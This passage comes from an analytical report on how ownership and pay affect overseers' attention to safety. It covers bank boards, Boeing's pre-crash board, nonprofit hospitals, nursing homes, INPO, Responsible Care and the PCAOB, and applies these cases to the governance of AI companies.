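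In the crisis study, firms with more shares in the hands of pension funds, mutual funds and other institutions took greater risks before the crisis and lost more during it. That is what one would expect if shareholders keep the gains from a gamble and leave others with part of the loss. The study can't show that directors without shares would protect the public better, because it counts any director who is not a full-time executive as independent, including former employees and people with large shareholdings.

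Expertise did not make boards more cautious either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks took more risk before the crisis if more of their independent directors had financial expertise. These banks did slightly better during the boom and much worse in the crisis. The researchers think the experts backed risks that seemed good for shareholders at the time. They found no support for the idea that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted.

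The experts may have done their job well by shareholders' standards. An earlier working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010), found that banks with a higher proportion of independent directors had lower risk by market measures. So independence was linked to lower risk and expertise to higher risk, although companies and regulators often ask for both. A machine learning researcher on an AI company's board would understand the tests, but whether she uses that understanding to delay a release or to defend one depends on what she wants and what the company has asked her to protect.

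### Giving people a different stake

If shares encourage gambling, a company could give its leaders no stake, or one that loses value when the company becomes less safe. Banks have done the second, mostly by accident, because many owe their executives pensions and deferred pay, which economists call inside debt. As *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* (2016) explains, no collateral or separate fund backs this debt, so if the bank defaults, its executives' claims rank with those of other unsecured creditors.

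The bank in the earlier example shows how this changes an executive's incentives. Suppose that in calmer times its assets are certainly worth $100 billion and it still owes $88 billion. It can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $14 billion or lose $20 billion, for an average loss of $3 billion. If the gamble succeeds, the shareholders have $26 billion. If it fails, they have nothing, and the creditors lose $8 billion. On average, the shareholders gain $1 billion and the creditors lose $4 billion. An executive who owns 0.1% of the shares can expect to gain $1 million by gambling. If she also held 0.1% of the debt, she could expect to lose $3 million overall.

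Studies of the crisis fit this reasoning. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2010) found that banks whose chief executives held more inside debt before the crisis had a lower risk of default during it, according to the summary in *Better Safe than Sorry?*, a later study of bank takeovers. Van Bekkum's *Inside Debt and Bank Risk* covered chief financial officers as well as chief executives. According to its abstract, banks whose top officers held more inside debt at the end of 2006 lost less market value from 2007 to 2009 and were less likely to get into financial distress. They also had better assets and did more traditional banking.

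These are correlations, and cautious people may choose cautious banks. An executive who expects her bank to survive for 30 years will be happier to accept a pension that it will owe her than one who plans to leave in three. Still, the pattern matches the theory's prediction and appears in several measures of risk.

*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann, proposed creating such incentives deliberately by tying bank executives' pay to a fixed percentage of the combined value of the bank's common shares, preferred shares and bonds. Executives would then share in the losses that a failed gamble imposes on bondholders. The paper also called for regulators to supervise how banks pay executives, since shareholders have little reason to discourage risks that creditors and taxpayers partly bear. But much of a bank's debt consists of insured deposits,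 so if losses are bigger than the bonds can absorb, the government covers the excess, and that excess does not reduce the executive's pay.

That gap would be far wider at an AI company. Its bonds would lose value if a catastrophe seemed likely to bankrupt it, and a leader paid in bonds would have more reason to avoid such a catastrophe than a leader paid in shares. But bondholders, like shareholders, can lose no more than they put in, so debt-like pay would make leaders more careful only about dangers to the company itself.

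### Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. In both cases, software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Regulators around the world then grounded the model.

By the usual standards, Boeing had a strong board. Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive, was the only company executive on it. The outside directors included former heads of an airline, an insurer and a medical device company, as well as a retired admiral and a former ambassador. Muilenburg was an engineer, but none of the outside directors had made a career of designing aircraft. The outside directors had a financial stake in Boeing, because it paid them partly in stock units that became shares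 only after they left the board.

This stake gave them a long-term interest in the company, and the crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion. But the stake didn't lead them to set up a way of learning about safety problems. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, using internal records the company had to hand over. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to go ahead. At that stage a judge has to assume that the shareholders' well-supported allegations are true, so her account of what happened was not established at trial.

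By that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it, so directors heard about it when Muilenburg chose to tell them. Some managers had seen warning signs that never reached the board.

The directors were slow even after the first crash. They first discussed it together nearly four weeks later, on a phone call that Muilenburg had made optional. In December 2018 the board raised the dividend by 20% and approved $20 billion of share buybacks. In February it postponed its own investigation until the official ones had finished. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, Boeing's shares closed at a record high.

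A director watching the value of her stock units would therefore have seen no sign of a problem. Boeing would probably also count as easy for outsiders to understand on Duchin and colleagues' index, since many analysts followed it. The directors could easily have obtained those analysts' forecasts of aircraft sales, but they needed to know what engineers and test pilots thought of the new software.

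### The duty to monitor safety

The Boeing ruling rests on a 1996 Delaware decision about Caremark, a health care company. Directors break their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for learning about the company's central risks, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. A plaintiff has to show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in the Caremark case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win.

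In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in practice by allowing a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had infected customers with listeria and killed three of them. Managers had followed many of the food safety rules, but the board had no system of its own to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" to a company that makes only food. Zurn applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing.

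Anthropic and OpenAI are also incorporated in Delaware, so either company's board would be taking a legal risk if it made no effort to learn about dangerous models. But the duty requires little more than an honest effort. Directors who read a safety report every quarter and reach a foolish conclusion have probably met that duty. OpenAI's committee can ask about any safety matter, but apparently nobody had to tell it about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. This resembles Boeing's ad hoc reporting, although Boeing had no such committee.

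The duty also protects the public only indirectly. Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, to recover what the directors' neglect cost it. The families of the people who died in the crashes had to bring separate claims. If an oversight failure harms many people outside the company but costs the company little, shareholders have little to recover and little reason to sue.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers, not the directors themselves, paid the money to Boeing. The settlement also required changes more directly related to safety. Boeing had to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such people on the board. It also had to separate the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from certain engineers.

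The board had already created a committee on aerospace safety in 2019. The following January, David Calhoun, who had led the independent directors during both crashes, became chief executive. Senior independent directors are often obvious replacements for a chief executive who fails, which gives them a stake that no rule on share ownership would cover. Nothing suggests that Calhoun was lenient with Muilenburg to get the job.

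The new arrangements did not end Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers had removed the four bolts that secured it and not put them back. Nobody died. By then the safety committee was more than four years old, and the board had the specialists the settlement called for. One accident can't show that the committee and the specialists made no difference, since nobody knows how many others they prevented. But Boeing could find no record of the work on the panel, so even a director who read every report would not have learned that the bolts were missing.

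## Nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes

American health care offers the largest test of whether people are safer when the organizations serving them cannot pay out profits. Nonprofit hospitals and nursing homes treat the same kinds of patients as for-profit ones, and official records show who died. Researchers can therefore compare results across millions of patients, whereas aircraft crash too rarely for a similar comparison of boards. On average, the nonprofits have slightly better results. But they also pursue revenue, and their boards have often monitored finances more closely than care.

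### Deaths in hospitals

In 2002 the Canadian researcher P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled studies that compared death rates at private for-profit and private nonprofit hospitals in the United States. *Does Ownership Matter?*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that they found a 2% higher risk of death at for-profit hospitals across 14 studies of adults that adjusted for differences between patients. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofits, about 51 would die at for-profits. The margin of error for the 2% figure ran from 0.3% to 3.8%. Six of the 14 studies found a statistically significant advantage for nonprofits, and one found the reverse.

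The gap was wider in maternity and dialysis care. One study of 1.6 million patients at maternity hospitals found that deaths around the time of birth were 9.5% more likely at for-profits, and eight studies of dialysis clinics found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profits. For-profit hospitals were also paid 19% more for their care than nonprofit hospitals.

The studies didn't assign patients to hospitals at random, so the for-profits may have treated people who were sicker in ways the records don't show. Nonprofits also run more teaching hospitals, but three of the studies excluded them and still found more deaths at for-profits. Staffing probably explains part of the gap. When two of the studies also adjusted for the number and qualifications of staff, the extra risk at for-profits fell from 6% to 4% in one and from 3% to 1% in the other.

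Newer research supports the point about staffing. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54% at nonprofits, even though the for-profits had much higher operating margins. But death rates don't always favor nonprofits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that 6.26% of heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals and 6.53% at nonprofits, though the for-profits had more patients return within 30 days. With differences this small, the result can depend on the illness studied and how long patients are followed.

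### Nursing homes

If nonprofits protect people who cannot judge quality, the difference should be clearer in nursing homes, where many residents are too ill or confused to complain or move out. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofits in 40 studies and for-profits in three. The other 39 had mixed results or found no clear difference.

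They then pooled the results for the four most common measures of quality:

| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or quality of staff | 11% higher | Yes |
| Pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 9% lower odds | Yes |
| Use of physical restraints | 7% lower odds | No |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 10% fewer | No |

The difference in staff time was about 25 minutes a day for each resident. Nonprofit homes had only about six fewer cases of pressure ulcers per 1,000 residents. The results varied widely between studies, and none of the explanations the reviewers had listed in advance accounted for the variation. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* cites the reviewers' estimate that American residents would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home, but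 that figure assumes ownership causes the whole difference.

Most of the studies came from the United States, and results from other countries conflict. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, an Australian study, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes in big cities, and a 17% higher risk in the nearer regional areas. Residents of both were about equally likely to need emergency care or an unplanned hospital stay, which is puzzling if worse care caused the extra deaths. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference in quality between nonprofit and for-profit homes.

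### When private equity buys a nursing home

A stronger test is to follow the same nursing home as its owner changes. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied purchases by private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. The firms' managers typically keep 20% of any gain in value. Of about 12,400 for-profit homes, the firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. The researchers tracked 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

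Private equity firms may pick homes that were already unusual. The researchers dealt with most of this problem by comparing each home with itself before and after the sale, and with other homes in the same area and year. But after a purchase, the homes also admitted healthier people, who cost less to look after. This change in patients would hide any harm from worse care.

To get around that, the researchers compared patients by how far they lived from a private equity home. Patients tend to choose a nearby home, and their distance from a private equity home has almost nothing to do with how ill they are. Of the patients who lived relatively close to one, 24% went to a private equity home, compared with 4% of those who lived relatively far away. The two groups were nearly identical in average age and in the proportions who were women or married, so a difference in their death rates is probably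 due to the homes.

As a simplified example, suppose that deaths were 0.4 percentage points more common in the nearer group. Only an extra 20% of that group went to a private equity home, so those patients must account for the whole difference, and their risk must have risen by 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2 percentage points.

The full calculation also gave about 2 percentage points. About one in six of all patients died during their stay or within 90 days after it, and private equity ownership raised that risk by 11%. A simple before-and-after comparison, which does not adjust for the change in patients, showed an increase of only 2%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that the purchases led to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. The method is most reliable for patients who choose a home because it is close, but a further analysis suggested a similar effect for the average patient.

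Changes in staffing help to explain the deaths. Nursing assistants, who wash residents, help them move about and keep infections down, worked 3% fewer hours. The homes employed more registered nurses for the sickest patients, and deaths rose proportionally more among patients who had arrived in better health. The bill for each stay rose by 8%, and Medicare paid nearly all of it. Earlier research found that patients hardly respond to published quality ratings, so a home can cut its staff without losing many customers.

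This is the best causal evidence on ownership in health care, but the study included only for-profit homes, so it doesn't directly show how nonprofits compare. The deaths came from replacing an ordinary profit motive with a stronger, shorter-term one. For anyone designing an overseer's pay, that suggests asking how soon she can sell her shares and how much of a loss she would bear, as well as whether she owns any.

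### Nonprofits and the California subsidy

The economist Mark Duggan used a change in public funding to test nonprofits' motives. In 1990 California created a programme to improve care for the poor by paying extra to hospitals that treated many of them. A hospital qualified only once 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It then received an extra payment for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. An average hospital just below the threshold could gain $3 million the next year by attracting a few more poor patients.

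Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, studied 397 hospitals and found that nonprofit managers chased this money no less eagerly than for-profit managers did, and spent no more of it on poor patients. Both differences should have appeared if nonprofit managers cared less about profits, because they can't take them home, and more about the poor.

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded in much the same way. Both drew Medicaid patients, who now brought in two payments, away from government hospitals. The government hospitals' share of these patients fell from 42% to 29% in five years. Private hospitals of both kinds continued to avoid uninsured patients, who brought in almost nothing, and the government hospitals' share of that group rose from 38% to 48%. Both kinds of private hospital put most of the new money into financial assets instead of better care for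 the poor. Government hospitals gained nothing either, because local authorities cut their subsidies by as much as the hospitals received. Infant deaths fell no faster in areas where many Medicaid patients had moved to private hospitals.

Duggan concludes that the people who run nonprofit hospitals are "no more altruistic" than their for-profit counterparts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nonprofits attract people who care mainly about the mission. But it doesn't contradict the studies of deaths and staffing, since a hospital can pursue a subsidy as eagerly as any business and still employ more nurses on each ward. A manager might also save a windfall as a precaution against a year of losses. And hospitals are unusual nonprofits, as Duggan notes, because they depend less than most on donations and volunteers.

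### What nonprofit boards paid attention to

Ownership studies don't examine what boards do. *Hospital governance and the quality of care* (Jha and Epstein, 2010) surveyed the board chairs of American nonprofit hospitals, and 722 replied. Only about half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities. About three-quarters put financial performance there, according to The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015).

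HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009) reports that finance was on the agenda of every board meeting at 93% of the hospitals, and quality at 63%. At most hospitals, quality took up less than a fifth of the board's time, and only 32% of boards received training in it.

Jha and Epstein deliberately sampled more hospitals from the top and bottom tenth on standard measures of treatment for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. Quality was one of the board's two main criteria for judging the chief executive, according to 60% of chairs at the best hospitals and 30% at the worst. Chairs said that 87% of boards at the best hospitals and 66% at the worst had at least moderate expertise in quality. Yet more than half of the chairs at the worst hospitals thought their hospital was better than average.

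Jha's explanation is that most of these directors are community leaders who join to help raise money, think of quality as the doctors' job and "don't want to step on doctors' toes". In *Quality of care low on hospital boards' priority list* (O'Reilly, 2009), James Reinertsen, a former hospital chief executive, says that boards tend to assume care is already good and look for leaders who can handle business problems. Neither explanation requires greed. The directors resemble the overseer in the earlier numerical example who would act on a hazard but never looks for one.

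The survey can't show that attentive boards cause better care, as Jha and Epstein acknowledge. A good chief executive might improve both the hospital and the board's agenda, and directors may be more willing to discuss quality when the results are good. Tsai, Jha and Gawande (2015), in *Hospital board and management practices are strongly related to hospital performance*, found a similar association. Parand, Dopson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, screened more than 15,000 articles and found only 19 usable studies, few of which measured patient outcomes.

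Boards whose members own no shares can still be attentive, as a comparison with England shows. Most English hospitals belong to the National Health Service, so their chairs have no ownership stake either. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Hospital boards need more focus on quality of care*, 72% of English chairs called patient safety or effective treatment their board's top priority, compared with 31% of American chairs. The English chairs also had more training in the subject.

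American boards may have improved since then. The American Hospital Association (2026) reports that 91% of boards used indicators of clinical quality, based on a late 2024 survey of chief executives at 1,059 hospitals and health systems. But a board can receive these indicators without doing much about them. In Jha and Epstein's survey, 72% of boards already reviewed a regular summary of quality figures, and many of them still ranked quality below finance. The share of health systems that pay their directors rose from 25% in 2018 to 35% in 2024. If pay makes directors more diligent, the effect should eventually be visible in their hospitals' results.

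### How far this applies to AI companies

Nobody at a nonprofit hospital owns shares in it, whereas Anthropic's ban on owning shares covers only its trustees. Even if nonprofit status caused the whole 2% difference in hospital deaths, that would not show what a ban on trustees alone achieves. OpenAI before 2019, when it was simply a nonprofit, would be a closer match to these hospitals.

Jha and Epstein's survey is more directly relevant because it concerns overseers. It shows that directors without a claim on the profits can neglect the care their hospital exists to provide. But it covered only nonprofits, so we can't tell from it whether directors with shares would have paid more or less attention to patients.

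Hospitals also have a lot of data. A researcher would need roughly 750,000 patients from each kind of hospital to detect a difference between 50 and 51 deaths per 1,000 by the usual statistical standards, and American hospitals treat enough patients to make that possible. An AI company releases only a few major models a year, and the disasters its overseers most fear may never have happened before. If hospital boards with regular figures on heart attack care could believe a poorly performing hospital was above average, an AI company's board could be wrong about safety for much longer before anything corrected the mistake.

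Because hospitals can measure the quality of care well, they can also motivate managers by tying pay to it, which gives managers a financial stake in the mission itself. Parand and colleagues found that tying pay to quality was associated with better care. Fried and Reiter's objection, that nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to reward it, applies much less to a hospital than to an AI company.

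Money can also dominate a board's attention when none of its members stands to gain. Jha and Epstein considered the focus on finance unsurprising given nonprofits' tight margins, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Hospital Patients Report Greater Satisfaction with Care*. A hospital can't care for patients if it can't pay its nurses. AI companies can similarly argue that they need money for computing power, and the OpenAI Foundation can argue that its work depends on the value of its shares. Competition may add to the financial pressure. In a companion paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits pursued California's subsidy more aggressively in areas where a larger share of hospitals were for-profit.

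## Self-regulatory bodies in nuclear power, chemicals and auditing

Nuclear plant owners have much more to lose from one another's failures than hospital directors do, because an accident at one plant may turn the public and the government against the whole industry. American electricity companies therefore created a body to inspect one another's plants, and it has a strong reputation even though the industry runs it. Chemical companies tried something similar with much less success. In auditing, Congress replaced the firms' reviews of one another with a board whose members are barred from sharing in the firms' profits.

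| Body | Who runs it | What they stand to lose | What a poor performer faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Mainly chief executives of nuclear utilities | Public support for their own plants | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a report to the government regulator |
| Responsible Care, in the 1990s | Chemical company executives | Part of the industry's reputation | Offers of help |
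| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | Five full-time members whom a federal agency appoints | Their jobs and reputations, but no profits | Published criticism, fines and bans |

### Inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, calls this an unusual step. The utilities oversee INPO, but they gave it the authority to press them for changes.

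After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO's methods as a possible model for oil companies. At that time INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. A third were its own staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from utilities just for that visit, and none of them could work for the company they were inspecting. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing a report and reviewing it with INPO's president. The inspectors also watched operators do simulator exercises.

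INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose site had earned a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, and a former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. Michael Morris, who chaired a utility with a nuclear plant, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was "the key to the success of INPO".

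Low grades also cost utilities money. They insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, which considered the grades when setting premiums and charged less for well-run sites. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and by 2010 none had tried. INPO kept its reports confidential, but it told the NRC, which can close a plant, about serious problems at particular plants.

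INPO also paid its inspectors about what the utilities paid similar staff. Government agencies often can't match industry salaries, so they struggle to hire people who know as much as those they inspect.

### Why the utilities had reason to be strict

In the earlier numerical example, shares made an overseer more vigilant only if the harm would cost her company more than blocking a release would. An inspector from another utility easily meets that condition, because her employer earns nothing from the plant she inspects and would lose nothing if it closed, but an accident there could hurt her employer badly.

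Suppose, using invented figures, that one of the 26 utilities saves $20 million a year by neglecting its training, which raises the yearly chance of a serious accident by 0.1 percentage points. An accident would cost that utility $5 billion and each of the others $2 billion, through tighter rules and lost public support. The extra risk costs the careless utility an expected $5 million a year, so it still comes out $15 million ahead. The other 25 together lose an expected $50 million a year and gain nothing. Each one's share is only $2 million, which may not be enough to justify one utility policing another by itself, but they can share the effort through a joint inspectorate. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, slightly less than $1 million per reactor.

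*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the best-known account of how the US nuclear industry changed after the Three Mile Island accident. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident. Afterwards, the utilities understood that they all depended on how the weakest of them performed.

Shared financial risk was not enough by itself, however. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that a 1975 change in the law required every plant operator to help pay for a major accident at any other plant. But operators would owe the money only after an accident, and they did not create a mutual insurer or an effective inspectorate until after the Three Mile Island accident. Even after that, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority, according to a presentation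 published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from what happened at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the company's directors. The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

Inspectors first reported declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a grade of 5, which they raised to a 4 in late 1986 after some improvement. The plant kept running for almost 15 months after its first 5, a grade that by 2010 was supposed to trigger a shutdown. The NRC did no better in this period. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes repeated penalties for staff errors and a June 1985 incident in which an inspector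 saw an operator apparently asleep.

In March 1987 the NRC was told that operators were sleeping in the control room, and within days it ordered the plant to shut down. Pate's letter identifies the whistleblowers as six General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired to make its operators more professional. They had first told the company's managers, without success. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but the NRC's report and Pate's letter both trace it to the engineers' tip. Philadelphia Electric was their employer's client, so the engineers had a commercial reason to keep quiet.

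INPO was more effective once the plant had closed. It told a committee of the company's directors that the recovery plan would not produce lasting change because the underlying problems were at headquarters. In September it rated the plant 5 again. Managers resisted showing INPO their internal interviews about the sleeping, but Pate insisted until they gave in. Witnesses in those interviews had described video games, rubber band fights, and everyone in the control room being asleep at once.

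In his letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but blamed senior managers for letting it develop. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February 1988. Other executives also lost their jobs.

Industry experts identified the problem early and judged the managers more harshly than the managers judged themselves. But more than two years of their private warnings did not fix it. INPO helped remove the executives only after a government agency had closed the plant, and people living nearby could not see the grades.

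### Whether plants became safer

A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, Claims Journal reports. By 2010 the figure was above 90%. The National Commission adds that emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that the industry's rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level.

Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, since the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and operators gained experience. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' own staff "the bulk of the credit" in ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*. INPO's task was also easier because repeated emergency shutdowns reduce a reactor's earnings, so many safety improvements paid for themselves.

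Some critics think INPO's success gave the government an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The Union of Concerned Scientists has said that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

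### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. The share of the public with a favourable view of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required a company to work on reducing its pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but ten years later it had never done so.

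King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked without penalties. They used official emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in the program, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

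King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how harmful they were, judging harm by the smallest spill the law required companies to report. That threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its type of product, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. A company counted as improved if the average score of its plants, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

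The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others in their line of business. From 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly changes, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. They concluded that the programme had not made members improve faster, but were more cautious about whether it had slowed them down.

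A comparison with the years before 1990 is harder to dismiss. Non-members' yearly reductions in total emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' grew by only about 2 points. This gap remained when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies. Campaigners and regulators may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme, in which case Responsible Care may have led non-members to cut their emissions.

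Chemical companies also depend on one another's reputations, so it isn't obvious why their scheme did so much worse than INPO. King and Lenox point out that outsiders found it hard to tell members apart, so a company could join, benefit from the programme's good name and change very little. A trade association can also protect an industry's reputation by improving public opinion of its factories without reducing their emissions.

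Nuclear utilities shared a reputation, which gave them a reason to prevent accidents but also the same temptation to hide their causes. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to emerge. Trout writes that the two settled abruptly under pressure from other plant owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties. The NRC filled this role for INPO, although by their count INPO had shown the NRC its assessment of a plant only twice. The chemical association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems, but King and Lenox's data end before that change, so they can't be used to tell whether it helped. Certification makes it harder to adopt the codes only on paper, but the company pays the auditor, and an auditor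 who confirms that a company has a programme for reducing pollution has not shown that it pollutes less.

### From peer review to an accounting board

Auditors check whether a company's accounts are honest, and until 2002 the big American audit firms reviewed each other's quality controls. Like INPO's inspectors, the reviewers were experts and had no share in the other firm's profits. But each firm knew that another big firm would soon review it, and nobody gathered the firms' heads to look at bad grades. Shortly after the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Deloitte gave a clean report on the quality controls of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. When Andersen collapsed, the surviving firms took over many of its clients, so a scandal at one firm did not hurt the others the way Three Mile Island hurt every utility.

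Congress responded by creating the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as NYSSCPA's *House Tax Bill Proposes Dismantling of PCAOB, Shifting Oversight to SEC* recounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Exactly two of the five must be, or have been, certified accountants. No member may share in an audit firm's profits or take payments from one, apart from fixed payments such as a pension. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a fee, so audit firms can't punish it by withholding money.

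The limit on accountants keeps the profession from controlling the board, but the board loses some expertise. This loss is smaller than it seems because most of the board's inspectors are experienced auditors.

Some of the best evidence on the inspections comes from foreign auditors of companies whose shares trade in the United States. Several governments refused to admit the board's inspectors, so the board could inspect some of these auditors but not others doing similar work. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that auditors work more carefully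 when a well-informed outsider might check their work.

### The KPMG leak

The ban on sharing profits did not prevent a serious case of capture. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, was getting poor inspection results and hired an employee of the board, who brought confidential information about which of KPMG's audits the board planned to inspect. A colleague at the board passed on more while seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. A third employee, who also hoped for a job at KPMG, stayed at the board and leaked later lists. KPMG partners used the lists to recheck and improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC.

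INPO seems more exposed than the PCAOB to capture through job prospects, since many of its inspectors are on loan from the industry and will return to it. But they normally return to their own employers, who want other companies' plants run safely. A PCAOB inspector who wants to return to private practice may well have to impress one of the few big firms she inspects. INPO also has less to leak, because every plant knows it will be inspected.

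### The board today

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC. Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that a procedural ruling that June meant the plan would need 60 votes in the Senate, which it was very unlikely to get.

The SEC has since reshaped the board without abolishing it. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC approved a budget of $362 million in January 2026, 9.4% less than the year before. The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, CFO Dive reported. The SEC's chairman said the cuts brought their pay closer to "the ethos of public service". Lower pay may attract people who care more about the work, or it may make a later job at an audit firm more tempting.

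JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, as a retired auditor from EY, another of the four biggest firms. By June he was planning to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The board still pursues misconduct, and in November it created five specialist enforcement units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

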